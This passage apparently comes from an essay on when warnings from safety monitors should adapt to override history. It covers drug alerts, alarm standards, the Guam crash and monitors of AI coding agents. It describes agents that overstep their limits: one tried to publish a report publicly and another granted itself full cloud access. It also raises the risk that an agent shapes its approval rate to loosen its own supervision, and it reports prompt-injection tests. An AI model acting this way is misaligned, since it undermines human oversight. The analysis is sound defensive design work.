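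Finally, a person should approve each change to the rules, as at Vanderbilt, and should check what the rule depends on. A rule might turn off a reminder because the patient is in hospice care, a fact about the case that explains why the reminder is unnecessary. Another rule might turn it off because the doctor has already seen forty alerts that day. That may predict overrides just as well, but it is a fact about the doctor and is unrelated to the danger. The Utah filter could use both kinds of feature, and its score doesn't distinguish between them. An approver can reject the second kind if the software's rules are readable.

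The Erasmus votes suggest that approvers should see independent labels before the override rate, or they may simply endorse it. Like anyone else, approvers can also tire of a stream of mostly useless messages, and only 96 of Vanderbilt's 1,727 suggestions had any support. Those 96 would each have removed about 2,900 alerts on average, so a hospital could rank suggestions by how many alerts they would remove and review a few each week.

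## Which warnings should stay fixed

Random samples and expiry dates let a hospital or company correct a filter's mistake after it happens. Some mistakes do too much damage before anyone can correct them, so designers should keep certain warnings out of the filter's control.

### What makes a warning fixed

A fixed warning is one whose display doesn't depend on how often people have overridden it. It need not appear every time, and people may still be able to override it.

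Claude Code's classifier checks whether an agent is about to send code to a public, private or trusted repository. Anthropic explains that the same upload can be routine or a leak, depending on its destination. A monitor that warned only about public repositories wouldn't flag most uploads. Its warning would still be fixed, because past approvals wouldn't affect when it appeared.

A fixed warning can be easy to override. An alert that doctors can dismiss with one click is still fixed if their dismissals never change later alerts. Software that starts blocking an action after people have overridden the warning twenty times has an adaptive hard stop. Claude Code's hard denies are both fixed and impossible to override within auto mode.

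Someone can therefore support fixed warnings without defending hard stops, which have delayed treatment for some patients, or pop-ups that ignore the facts of the case. People can still rewrite or retire a fixed warning when they learn something new about the danger. A large number of overrides may prompt them to review it, but they need other evidence before they change it.

### When a warning is worth its cost

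A warning is worth showing when

*p* × *a* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the danger is real, *a* is the chance that, if so, the warning changes the action, *L* is the loss this change prevents, and *c* is the burden on people's attention, including the time they spend on the warning and any attention it takes from other warnings. This is the earlier calculation of the harm from suppression, applied to a single warning, with *a* in place of *h*.

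Suppose that *c* is 1 and stands for about ten seconds of a developer's time. Two invented warnings then compare as follows:

| | Deleting a customer database | Overwriting a draft file |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| *a* | 0.14 | 0.5 |
| *L* | 1,000,000 (about 2,800 hours of work) | 50 (about eight minutes) |
| *p* × *a* × *L* | 140 | 0.5 |
| Decision | Keep | Suppress |
| Override rate, if people override every false alarm | 99.99% | 99% |

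The warning worth keeping has the higher override rate. Its *a* is close to 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. If *a* fell to 5%, the share they refused after fifty prompts, the warning's benefits would still be 50 times its drawbacks.

If developers stop reading the database warning almost entirely and *a* falls to 0.0005, the product drops to 0.5 and, under the rule, the warning should be suppressed. But *p* × *L* is still 1,000, so each time the warning appears, the expected loss is a thousand times the burden of reading it. Suppressing the warning would save ten seconds and leave nearly all of that loss in place. A low *a* is a reason to redesign the warning or send it to someone else.

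Designers should therefore compare *p* × *L* with *c* before they consider how people respond. Since *a* can't exceed 1, no warning can be worth more than *p* × *L*. For the draft file, *p* × *L* is 1, so a developer who heeded every correct warning would only break even, and a better message couldn't improve on that.

Escalation usually takes more attention than an ordinary prompt. It is worthwhile if *p* × *L* × (increase in *a*) is greater than the increase in *c*. If a colleague's review of the database deletion takes ten minutes, or 60 units, and raises *a* from 0.14 to 0.8, it prevents another 660 units of loss for 59 more units of attention. The increase in *c* also has to include any harm from delaying justified deletions.

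Another kind of redesign raises *p* by making the warning more specific. *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms* describes a project that started with the interaction alerts that doctors at an Arizona hospital overrode most often, each more than 1,000 times in three months. The researchers wrote rules that use data from the patient's record to make these alerts more specific. They used override counts to choose which alerts to repair, and drug experts judged the evidence about the danger.

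The rule depends on guesses for *p* and *L*, and a large enough guess for *L* can justify any warning. Anyone who proposes a warning should at least describe how the loss would happen, preferably with a real case. It also helps to check how wrong the guesses could be before the decision changes. The database warning would still be worth showing if *p* were a hundred times smaller. The decision to suppress the draft-file warning is much less secure, because that warning would become worth showing if *p* were just over twice as large.

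### Four reasons to fix a warning

The rule decides whether to show a warning now. It leaves open whether override history should be able to change that decision later.

One reason to keep a warning fixed is that the harm it guards against could be irreversible or very large. A filter that learns from experience has to make some mistakes, which is acceptable when each one wastes a few minutes, but not when the first one publishes confidential work. In one incident inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode blocked it. If the report had gone out, the company could have deleted the page, but not any copies that strangers had made.

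Fixing the warning for every action that is irreversible or could be disastrous can cover too much, since nobody can unsend an email and almost any command could be disastrous in the wrong place. Considering only reversibility can also cover too little. When someone at Anthropic asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, the agent chose a role with full control of the cloud account. Granting that role damages nothing, and an administrator can withdraw it in a minute, but until then its holder can do almost anything. Designers should ask what an action makes possible, and keep a warning fixed only if they can describe a specific large loss that could follow.

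Another reason to keep a warning fixed is that the danger is rare, so the override history, like a small sample of reviewed overrides, will probably contain no examples of it. With the numbers in the table, someone stops a real database deletion about once in every 7,100 warnings. A filter that examined 1,000 of those warnings would have an 87% chance of seeing only overrides, even though the warning is worth 140 times its cost. Records of harm have the same problem. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) found no adverse drug events in 43 overridden alerts about "contraindicated" drug pairs, which doctors should normally never combine. That result is compatible with a harm rate of up to about 7%.

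Rarity alone is a weak reason to keep a warning fixed, though. People can think of endless rare dangers, and a record with too few cases can't show whether a warning is useful. There has to be other evidence of the danger, such as an accident elsewhere. How rare a danger appears also depends on whose history the filter uses. Hedwig learns from one developer in one repository, who may never see an agent delete a live database. A company with a million users might have hundreds of such cases to study, but they would be in its incident reports, not its approval logs.

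A third consideration is who suffers the harm. A developer who approves the deletion of her own test files shows that she accepts the risk, but her approval to delete customers' records doesn't show that the customers accept it. This criterion is harder to apply in hospitals, because patients bear the risk of nearly every override. Used alone, it would keep every drug alert fixed, including the useless ones, even though doctors have the training and the duty to decide on a patient's behalf.

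It works better as a reason to change whose responses count. At Erasmus, the surgeons knew their patients needed potassium alerts that every pharmacist would have dropped. Similarly, a company could let the team that owns a database, rather than whoever is running an agent, decide whether warnings about it may adapt.

Finally, the AI agent being monitored may be able to influence the override rate, because how often people approve its requests depends partly on which requests it makes, when it makes them and how it describes them. It could do this unintentionally. If its developers train it partly on whether people approve its requests, the training may favour requests that are easy to approve over requests that are safe. A monitor that relaxes as approvals accumulate would then let the agent loosen its own supervision.

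Read strictly, this rule would forbid monitors from adapting to any agent, since every agent affects its approval rate a little. A company could instead let refusals tighten a warning about serious harm, but never let approvals loosen it. The warning wouldn't be fixed, but the agent couldn't weaken it by collecting approvals. For minor harms, the monitor could adapt based on records the agent can't write to, such as those kept by a backup server.

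A reasonable policy is to keep a warning fixed if the possible loss is very large or permanent and at least one of the other three conditions also holds. If the policy didn't require such a loss, the fixed set would soon include most warnings from hospitals and monitors. The second requirement excludes large dangers that people meet often and judge well, since override history can be useful there if independent reviewers check it.

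### Drug lists, industrial plants and browsers

Hospitals have tried to agree on a short list of drug interactions that always deserve a warning. In 2010, a US government office commissioned work in which Phansalkar, Desai and colleagues reviewed twenty years of research and then consulted a panel of 15 people from hospitals, database companies and bodies involved in regulating medicines (*Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, 2013).

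The panel settled on five criteria: the interaction's severity, its probability, what the doctor would have to do about it, the patient's characteristics, and the strength of the evidence. The first two correspond closely to *L* and *p*, and the panel considered the likelihood of harm just as important as its severity. The severity criterion also includes the chance that the suggested response would prevent the harm, since stopping a drug prevents no loss if the damage happens anyway. One panellist wanted stricter ratings where doctors could easily use another drug, because there is then less reason to accept any risk.

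The five criteria do not include override rates. An expert panel later produced a high-priority list of 360 pairs made up from 86 drugs, and *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank* does not name override rates among the factors for that list either. Phansalkar's panel did, however, suggest taking account of a doctor's earlier responses, for example when she renews a combination that she has already judged appropriate for the same patient. This is sensible for ordinary interactions but riskier for a pair on the high-priority list, because the patient's kidneys may have got worse since she decided.

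Agreement on a list has not produced uniform warnings. *Variation in high-priority drug-drug interaction alerts across institutions and electronic health records* reports that US health care organisations handled the listed interactions differently in tests with simulated orders. Listing an interaction also doesn't ensure that doctors pay attention to the alert. In a study by Edrees and colleagues, doctors overrode 87.3% of the alerts that had once been hard stops, almost always wrongly. These alerts meet the policy's conditions because the harm can be fatal and falls on the patient, but they also need a form that raises *a*.

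Refineries and chemical plants traditionally apply a stricter test. Siemens (2021) describes one of the most important principles of their main alarm standard, the International Society of Automation's ISA-18.2, which is that a plant should not configure an alarm if nothing unacceptable would happen when the operator fails to respond. This test depends on the consequences of ignoring an alarm, which an override rate does not measure.

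The standard also allows for a class of "highly managed" alarms, such as those that protect lives, with stricter requirements than ordinary alarms for matters like training and testing. According to ISA (2016), a proposed change to an alarm starts with "identification", in which people use various methods to find alarms that the plant may need to add or change. The proposal then goes to "rationalization", a review of whether the alarm is justified. Operators' constant dismissals of an alarm could reasonably prompt a proposal to change it, but reviewers would still have to decide whether the alarm is justified. Reviews like this take engineers' time, which is another reason to reserve special treatment for a few alarms.

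Web browsers have a warning that users can't dismiss. A secure website proves its identity with a certificate, and if the certificate fails a check, the browser usually shows a warning and lets the user continue. But a bank can use the HTTP Strict Transport Security standard to make browsers refuse any such connection to its site. Customers then see an error page with no button to continue. The instruction lasts for a period the bank chooses, often a year, regardless of how many people have clicked through certificate warnings elsewhere.

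This example fits the policy less well, because the customer who would click through is often the one who would lose money. The better argument for keeping the warning fixed is that someone intercepting the connection could trigger it repeatedly, so clicks would be weak evidence that the connection is safe. False alarms do occur, such as when the bank forgets to renew its certificate and browsers lock out every customer until it does. The lockout inconveniences customers, but it gives the bank, the only party able to fix the problem, a strong reason to act quickly.

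### The altitude warning at Guam

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 flew into a hill about three miles from the airport on Guam, a US island in the Pacific, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran air traffic control there, had a system for preventing such accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its letter *Safety Recommendation* (2000) explains that the system alerts controllers when an aircraft drops below a safe altitude, or is about to, so they can warn the pilots.

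At Guam the system had produced so many nuisance alerts that staff had switched it off almost everywhere. NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) sets out how this happened:

- In March 1993, staff prepared settings that limited the warning to a ring one nautical mile wide, between 54 and 55 nautical miles out.
- Local, regional and technical staff reportedly agreed to use these settings temporarily, until they found a better solution. Nobody could produce a record of the agreement.
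- The settings took effect in February 1995. That July, an evaluation of the facility noted that the warning was inhibited, but it stayed that way.
- In April 1996, new software went into use with the same settings.

The temporary measure had been in place for two and a half years when the aircraft crashed. The *Aircraft Accident Report* describes a simulation in which the system would have sounded an alert 64 seconds before impact without the inhibited area. FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022) reprints the investigators' conclusion that this was enough time for controllers to reach the crew and for the crew to avoid the hill. The investigators found that the crew's handling of the approach was the probable cause of the accident and that the inhibition contributed to it.

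The warning might still have failed. Judging by the times in the transcripts, the controller was talking to a colleague at another centre when it would have sounded. A separate radar display generated an alert six seconds before impact, but he did not notice it. The captain also failed to react properly to the aircraft's ground-proximity system and to his first officer's call to abandon the landing. So *a* was well below 1, but with so many lives at stake it didn't have to be high.

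Looking only at Guam exaggerates the case for keeping the warning, because Guam stands out only for the crash that happened there. A fairer estimate would count the nuisance alerts at all 193 sites that had the system. If each site produced 18 a day for two and a half years, the total would be about 3.2 million. If the only benefit was a 14% chance of preventing this one crash, the system would save one life for every 99,000 nuisance alerts. At ten seconds of a controller's attention per alert, that is about 280 hours for each life saved. These assumptions are rough, but the estimate favours keeping the warning by a wide margin.

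Three of the four reasons for keeping a warning fixed applied at Guam. The harm was enormous and permanent, such crashes were too rare for one airport's alert history to reveal, and the risk fell on passengers rather than on the controllers whom the alerts annoyed. The people in charge treated a large number of useless alerts as a reason to do without the useful one. Although no software there learned from overrides, such software could make the same mistake.

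They could also have adjusted the warning's settings. The FAA restored the warning on 23 August, 17 days after the crash, with new settings that reduced the excessive alerts. The 18 alerts a day in the estimate above remained after this change, and staff were still working to reduce them. A rule keeping the warning fixed would have allowed the change, because the new settings altered how the system judged an aircraft's altitude and did not depend on how often controllers had ignored the warning.

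### What EU law asks of human oversight

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires designers to build "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

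The law uses "override" to mean rejecting an AI system's output, so a developer who heeds a monitor's warning and refuses an agent's command is overriding the agent in the legal sense. If the monitor were also a high-risk AI system, its overseers would need a way to reject its output too, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". That arguably favours hard stops with a route for appeal over blocks that nobody can lift.

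Article 14 requires oversight to match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. This fits a choice based on *p* × *L* better than one based on clicks, although the Article does not address override rates or adaptive warnings. A monitor that suppressed warnings until people approved everything unread could fall short of effective oversight, even if it suppressed each warning in response to their behaviour.

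One provision comes close to a fixed check. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces, before anyone acts on it. This requirement applies even after a long run of correct matches, and the person an error would harm is not one of those confirming the match. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

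None of this applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union changed the start dates, so Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An ordinary coding agent probably falls outside the high-risk categories.

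The duty concerning automation bias may also achieve little, because a developer who has read a notice about the bias still has fifty prompts to answer. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

### Keeping the fixed set small and current

Defenders of adaptation can object that people also dismiss fixed warnings out of habit. Doctors in Singapore dismissed the same catheter alert faster and faster, and the near-hard stop in Pennsylvania weakened within months. Fixed warnings can also go out of date. When the FAA checked all its sites after the Guam crash, it found that staff at Fayetteville, North Carolina, had never adapted the altitude warning's settings to a new radar.

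Developers get into the habit of dismissing warnings they see often, which is a good reason to keep the fixed set small. If a monitor fixes ten types of warning and each appears once a month, a developer gets ten serious interruptions a month and can reasonably read them all. If it fixes 500, the developer goes back to clicking through them, and *c* rises for every warning in the set. Narrower permissions can also keep the set small by removing some of the dangers.

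A fixed warning doesn't always have to go to a person. A model that doesn't tire, like auto mode's classifier, can check for the same danger every time and involve a person only when someone wants to appeal. It also misses some kinds of danger, so a fixed warning still needs regular testing.

The owners of a warning need evidence other than overrides to keep it current. That evidence can come from accidents, near misses and changes to the system, since a new model or database can create or remove a danger. After the Guam crash, the FAA used its own aircraft to test the altitude warning at 23 sites and found an area at Florence, South Carolina, where nobody had known the warning was inhibited. It then began requiring such tests whenever it commissioned a new radar, and periodically afterwards.

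Phansalkar and colleagues report that their panel also wanted periodic reviews but warned that these take a great deal of expert work. A hospital that has customised its list may have to review it again each time the database company sends an update. The panel recommended following the example of the Netherlands, where a pharmacists' association maintains a national list. Companies that run AI agents could similarly share the work of maintaining a list for common dangers, such as publishing passwords, and keep their own lists for dangers specific to their systems.

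The panel would have let these reviews consider data on doctors' responses. Such data can help reviewers, because a sudden rise in overrides may mean that a sensor has failed or a rule no longer fits the work. But reviewers should have to find that fault, or show that the danger has gone, before they weaken the warning. They should also record who agreed to the change, why, and when somebody will check it again. At Guam, investigators could find no record of the agreement to switch the warning off.

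## How to measure the harm done by suppression

An aircraft crash revealed the harm done by switching off the altitude warning at Guam. Most hidden warnings will never leave such clear evidence, so a company or hospital that hides one has to look for the harm.

### What to count

Suppression harm is the harm that people would have prevented if a monitor had shown them a warning it hid. Suppose a company's monitor hides a warning on 10,000 actions, and 40 of those actions do damage. If people would have stopped eight of the 40 after seeing the warning, the suppression harm is eight events, because the other 32 would have happened anyway. In the earlier formula, *n* is 10,000, *p* is 0.4% and *h* is 20%. An investigator can count the 40 damaging actions with enough work, but can't count the eight directly because that number depends on what people would have done if they had seen the warning.

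The figures hospitals usually report don't measure the harm done by suppressing alerts. A drop in the number of warnings shows only how many were removed. The acceptance rate can rise just because the hospital removed alerts that people always overrode. In satisfaction surveys, staff can rate the interruptions they had, but not a warning they needed and never saw. All three figures could improve at a hospital that hid one vital alert along with fifty useless ones.

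### Alerts that stopped and nobody noticed

The case for adapting assumes that somebody would notice a large loss. Two alerts that stopped working at Brigham and Women's Hospital provided an accidental test of this assumption. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated both failures in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*.

One alert reminded doctors to check the thyroid function of patients who had taken amiodarone, a heart drug, for at least a year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the alert. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, so their reminders continued, and the total fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones. In February 2013 the reminder failed to appear while one of the researchers was demonstrating the system on made-up patients. By then the system had failed to show an estimated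 9,774 reminders, or 29% of those it should have shown.

The team then graphed all 201 active alerts and found a worse case. An alert for the lead tests that Massachusetts law requires for two-year-olds had not fired for 850 days. Somebody had apparently added conditions for the child's sex and smoking status by mistake and left the values blank, so no child matched. Somebody later removed the conditions, again without recording it. About 177,000 alerts failed to fire, though one child could account for many of them.

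By contrast, staff reported extra alerts quickly. When a software upgrade caused the system to recommend mammograms and Pap smears for a two-month-old boy, many users reported it immediately. They also reported a faulty heart-drug alert almost at once.

Of the 29 hospital information chiefs who answered a survey by Wright and colleagues, 27 had seen at least one alert malfunction. Those who had seen one may have been more likely to reply, but the problem clearly isn't confined to one hospital. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more cases from various organisations, including some in which alerts failed to appear.

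A lack of complaints is therefore very weak evidence that a hidden warning was useless. The researchers estimated how many alerts were missing, not how many diagnoses were missed, so these cases don't show how many patients were harmed.

### Reviewing what the monitor hid

A monitor can record a warning without displaying it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* reports that the Mayo Clinic's system logged about 51 million alert events in six months, 92.7% of them from alerts that were passive or never displayed. For an AI agent, the log should also keep what a reviewer would need to judge the action later, such as the command, the files it touched and the user's request.

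Reviewers then judge a random sample of the suppressed warnings. They shouldn't know whether the monitor showed a warning, what the developer answered or how things turned out. A reviewer who knows that nothing went wrong will tend to call the action safe. Mixing in some warnings that the monitor did show helps to hide which ones were suppressed, and reveals whether reviewers are approving everything.

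A review of hidden warnings estimates *p*, the share that were about real dangers. It can't estimate *h*, the share of those real warnings that people would have heeded. But *h* can't exceed 1, so *p* alone sets an upper limit on the harm from suppression. If a company could tolerate all of those dangers going ahead, it doesn't need to know *h*.

Reviewers will often find no dangerous cases in a random sample, which only puts an upper limit on the true rate. If that rate is *r*, the chance of finding none in *n* cases is (1 − *r*)^*n*, or approximately *e*^(−*rn*). This chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate is about 3/*n* (the "rule of three"). After 30 clean cases, the limit is still 10%. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, reviewers need about 3,000 clean cases, which take 100 hours to review at two minutes each. If they find one dangerous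 case, they need about 4,700 cases in total.

The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every danger. If they miss half, the limit doubles. It further assumes that cases are independent, which matters for tests of AI agents. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, outsiders tried 72 attacks with planted instructions, ten times each, against Claude models running in auto mode. None of the 720 attempts succeeded. If those count as 720 independent cases, the upper limit on the success rate is about 0.4%. But ten tries at the same attack are much alike, and if each set of ten counts as one case, there are only 72 cases and the limit is about 4%.

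### Planting known dangers

A seeded test places a known dangerous case among ordinary ones to see whether the system catches it. The largest example comes from the Leapfrog Group, an American organisation that surveys hospitals about safety. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) describes the method. A hospital enters fictitious patients, with diagnoses and laboratory results, into its real ordering system. A clinician then orders medicines for them and records the system's response to each order. Nearly all the dangerous orders come from real cases in which a patient was injured or died.

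The test also includes harmless control orders, so a hospital can't score well by warning about everything. It has a limit of six hours, and each hospital gets a slightly different version. These are the average shares of dangerous orders that set off a warning or a block:

| | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All orders | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic checks, such as allergies and interactions | 69.8% | 85.6% |
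| Advanced checks, such as laboratory results and age | 29.6% | 46.1% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's diagnosis | 20.4% | 33.2% |

Only 157 hospitals took the test in 2009, compared with 1,812 in 2018, so the two columns cover different groups of hospitals. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent scores average about 75%.

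Co and colleagues came closer to measuring what hospitals lose by hiding alerts. They ran the test on one commercial alert database with every alert switched on, and it caught 94% of the dangerous orders. Hospitals using the same product in 2018 caught 65.7% on average. For orders that could kill, the database caught 100% and the hospitals 81.2%. In one group of 16 hospitals that shared the same software, scores on the 2024 test ranged from 26% to 89%, so local choices clearly make a large difference.

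Suppression explains only part of that gap. Many hospitals keep poor records of which patients are pregnant, for instance, so an alert about harm to a fetus can't appear even when it is switched on. The database's maker also took part in the study and has an interest in hospitals using more of it. A hospital that switched on every alert would overwhelm its doctors with false alarms, and a few control orders barely measure that problem.

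The Leapfrog test checks whether a warning appears, but doctors might still override it. Co and colleagues cite an earlier study in which preventable drug injuries were 43% lower for every five-point rise in a hospital's score. If alerts alone caused that, a 20-point rise would prevent nearly 90% of such injuries, which is hard to believe, and hospitals that score well are probably careful in other ways too.

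Seeded tests can measure people as well as software, as Anthropic did with its 1,053 testers. A company could combine these tests with blinded review. If the review puts *p* at 0.4%, and people stop 20% of seeded dangers when they see the warning, then hiding it 10,000 times would let through about eight dangerous events that people would have stopped. This estimate is reliable only if the seeded cases resemble real ones, and designers can't plant a danger they haven't thought of. Anthropic warns that its classifier's 7% miss rate on synthetic attacks may not hold for real traffic.

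Despite these limits, a seeded test is the only quick way to check how a monitor would handle a catastrophe that has never happened at the company. It also catches silent failures with little effort. Checking the record of one fictitious two-year-old every morning would have exposed the broken lead alert on the first day it failed.

### Comparing patients who got the warning with those who didn't

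None of these methods directly measures the effect of showing a warning. That requires comparing similar cases with and without the warning.

Studies usually measure the harm done by suppressing alerts by comparing outcomes before and after. NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group, cut its flu vaccine alerts for inpatients from 23.0 per patient per day in the 2017–18 season to 3.2 in 2020–21. Vaccine ordering fell from 90.8% to 79.4%. NYU Langone's *Flu vaccine best practice alert (BPA) daily firings reduced significantly* suggests that the COVID-19 pandemic may explain the fall in ordering, since trials before the pandemic had found no change in vaccination. That is possible, but these figures can't separate the effect of the pandemic from the effect of cutting alerts.

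*Creating a Learning Health System through Rapid-Cycle, Randomized Testing* (Horwitz, Kuznetsova and Jones, 2019) lists other weaknesses of such comparisons, including regression to the mean. A hospital that changes its alerts after an unusually bad month will probably have a better month next, whether or not the change helped. Staggering the change helps, as in the Dutch intensive care trial, where units switched in random order. A pandemic then affects both units that have switched and units that haven't, so researchers can separate its effect from that of the switch. Companies could stagger changes across teams of developers in the same way, which would help when a new AI model arrives halfway through.

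Randomising individual cases is stronger still, and NYU Langone now does it routinely. The hospital's *Rapid Randomized Controlled Trial Lab Research* reports that the programme began in 2018 with staff costing less than $350,000 a year and has since completed 47 trials. The record system itself assigns each patient to one version of an alert, and the team chooses safety measures before each launch, according to Austrian's *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support*.

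In 2023, NYU Langone randomised patients to two versions of its flu vaccine alert. The first appeared whenever a nurse opened a certain part of the record, and the second appeared once at admission and then only after the discharge order. *Flu vaccine best practice alert 2023 (BPA) daily firings reduced significantly* reports that alerts fell from 5.8 to 1.6 per admission with the second version, and that 8.9% of those patients were vaccinated, compared with 11.0% in the first group (p = 0.04).

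NYU Langone directly measured the harm from cutting warnings, though in missed vaccinations and not in illness. About one vaccination was lost for every 200 alerts removed. NYU Langone suggests that the extra alerts may not be worth it. At ten seconds each, they would take about 33 minutes of nursing time per vaccination, and another hospital might gladly spend that time.

Another trial concerned a blood clot prevention alert that staff overrode more than 90% of the time. The old version appeared to every staff member who opened the patient's record, while the new one appeared only to two of the responsible clinicians. NYU Langone's *Program to safely reduce VTE prophylaxis best practice alert (BPA) firings* covers 8,099 hospital stays. Preventive treatment was on time in 81% of cases in both groups. The hospital reports no increase in clots, with 13 under the old alert and nine under the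 new one.

But 22 clots are too few to show that the new alert is as safe. If the groups were about equal in size, the data fit anything from a 70% fall in clots to a 62% rise. The matching rates of preventive treatment are better evidence, because thousands of patients received it and a drop of more than about two percentage points would probably have shown up.

The result also depends on whether a study randomises individual warnings or whole teams. In the hospital's first flu alert trial, two versions of the alert did equally well, but Horwitz and colleagues then realised that practically every nurse had seen both, because each nurse cared for patients in both groups. Similarly, if the same developer sees some warnings and not others, any gain in attention (*G* in the earlier formula) reaches both groups and cancels out. This is useful for isolating the loss from hiding warnings, but it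 misses the gain. To measure the net effect, a company has to randomise whole teams, which takes more cases because people on the same team behave alike.

### Why rare harms need another measure

Suppose hiding a warning doubles the rate of some harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from rate *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

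| Rate with the warning | Rate without it | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 235,000 |

The clot trial would have needed about 7,300 patients in each group to detect a doubling, and it had roughly 4,000. Uneven groups require more cases. If a monitor still shows only 5% of the warnings, detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 173,000 cases in total, compared with 47,000 for an even split.

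Few single organisations have that many cases of one warning. Alruwaili and colleagues note that the evidence for software that learns which alerts to suppress comes from single-site studies. Large trials that measure actual harm are possible, however. VTE-AI, a randomised trial in Tennessee hospitals whose researchers include Franklin and Embi, will test whether an alert driven by a predictive model reduces the number of patients who develop clots in hospital. Although VTE-AI adds an alert, a trial that removed one could count clots in the same way.

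The rarest and worst harms are too infrequent for any feasible comparison to find enough of them, and researchers should not wait for more. Seeded tests avoid this problem because the tester supplies the dangerous cases. Researchers can also count near misses, which are more common.

*A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find near misses in hospital logs by searching for orders that a clinician cancels within ten minutes and then places for a different patient within the next ten. The researchers phone clinicians soon afterwards to check that these were mistakes. In one year at their health system, 11,537 of 21.4 million orders fitted this pattern when the limit for cancelling was loosened to 30 minutes. That is about 32 a day, enough for a trial that split orders evenly to detect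 a 10% rise within four months.

A company could count similar events in an agent's records, such as a developer restoring a file soon after the agent deleted it, or cancelling a password just after the agent posted it. But a near miss is an error that someone caught, sometimes because of the warning, so hiding the warning could reduce the number of near misses while more errors go through. The company should therefore count errors that people would discover without the warning, such as a missing file.

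### Is it fair to withhold warnings at random?

Showing a random few warnings means withholding the rest, usually from people who never agreed to it. Horwitz and colleagues consulted their hospital's ethics board before they began, and it classed the projects as quality improvement, partly because they carried minimal risk and aimed to get recommended care to more patients. Patients and staff can't opt out of the tests. In an article from NYU Langone, Horwitz stresses that the tests don't deprive patients of effective interventions. The 2023 flu trial makes that harder to accept, because one group of patients got fewer vaccinations.

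A better defence of randomly withholding warnings is that hospitals and companies often change warnings for everybody and seldom measure the result. If a company was going to hide a warning from all its developers, it could instead keep showing it to a random tenth. Fewer people would lose the warning, and comparing the two groups may reveal that hiding it was a mistake. Intuition about which group is safer can also be wrong, as the ethics board in the Pennsylvania hard-stop trial found.

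This defence holds only if the company already had a decent reason to hide the warning. Horwitz and colleagues prefer to randomise things that are already scarce, such as phone calls to discharged patients when there aren't enough staff to call everyone. Attention may be scarce in the same way, but there is little evidence that hiding one warning frees attention for another.

Randomising also stops being fair once people have good reason to think one version is better. When Austrian's team found basic flaws in the flu alert, it gave the corrected version to everyone. Horwitz and colleagues say that tests of whether a treatment is itself safe belong in a proper clinical trial. By the same reasoning, nobody should randomly hide warnings about fatal drug pairs or about the publication of customer records. Those warnings belong in the fixed set, where seeded tests can check them without putting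 anyone at risk.

For the rest, a company should tell its staff that it runs such tests, even if it doesn't say when. It should also get the agreement of whoever would bear the loss.

### A protocol for hiding one warning

Suppose a company's AI agents delete old folders in a shared test environment, and a monitor prompts a developer each time. Someone proposes hiding the prompt when nobody has opened the folder for 30 days, which would remove 20,000 prompts a month. The environment is backed up nightly, so a wrong deletion usually wastes half an hour and the warning doesn't have to appear every time. But a colleague might keep rarely used data in such a folder.

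1. **Baseline (one month).** The monitor shows every prompt. The company counts how often somebody restores a deleted folder from the backup within a week. Say this happens after 0.5% of the prompts that the proposal would remove.
2. **Shadow period (one month).** The monitor records which prompts it would hide but still shows them all. This is the only stage at which the company can see both the new rule's decision and the developer's answer for every case. Blinded reviewers judge 3,000 of these prompts at random, and separately check every one that a developer refused. If the random sample contains no deletion that the backup couldn't repair, the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. That could still mean 20 a month, so the software should also confirm that a backup exists before it deletes anything.
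3. **Seeded cases (before launch, then daily).** Testers plant folders modelled on past accidents, along with harmless ones, in a copy of the environment. The author of the rule doesn't get to see them. The monitor has to warn about every dangerous folder.
4. **Launch, with a random tenth still shown.** Each month developers see 2,000 of the prompts and the monitor hides 18,000. The random draw takes place after the agent has issued its command, so the agent can't learn which deletions a person will check. Over three months this gives about an 86% chance of detecting a rise in restored folders from 0.5% to 0.8%.
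5. **A stopping rule, written before launch.** All the prompts return if a hidden one precedes a loss that the backup can't repair, if the monitor misses a seeded case, or if a monthly check finds significantly more restored folders in the hidden group. Checking three times raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 11%. The company can accept that, because a false alarm only brings back some prompts. Someone other than the author of the rule should have the power to stop it.
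6. **An expiry date.** The prompts return after six months, or sooner if the company adopts a new model or puts new kinds of data in the environment. Renewal requires a fresh shadow sample.

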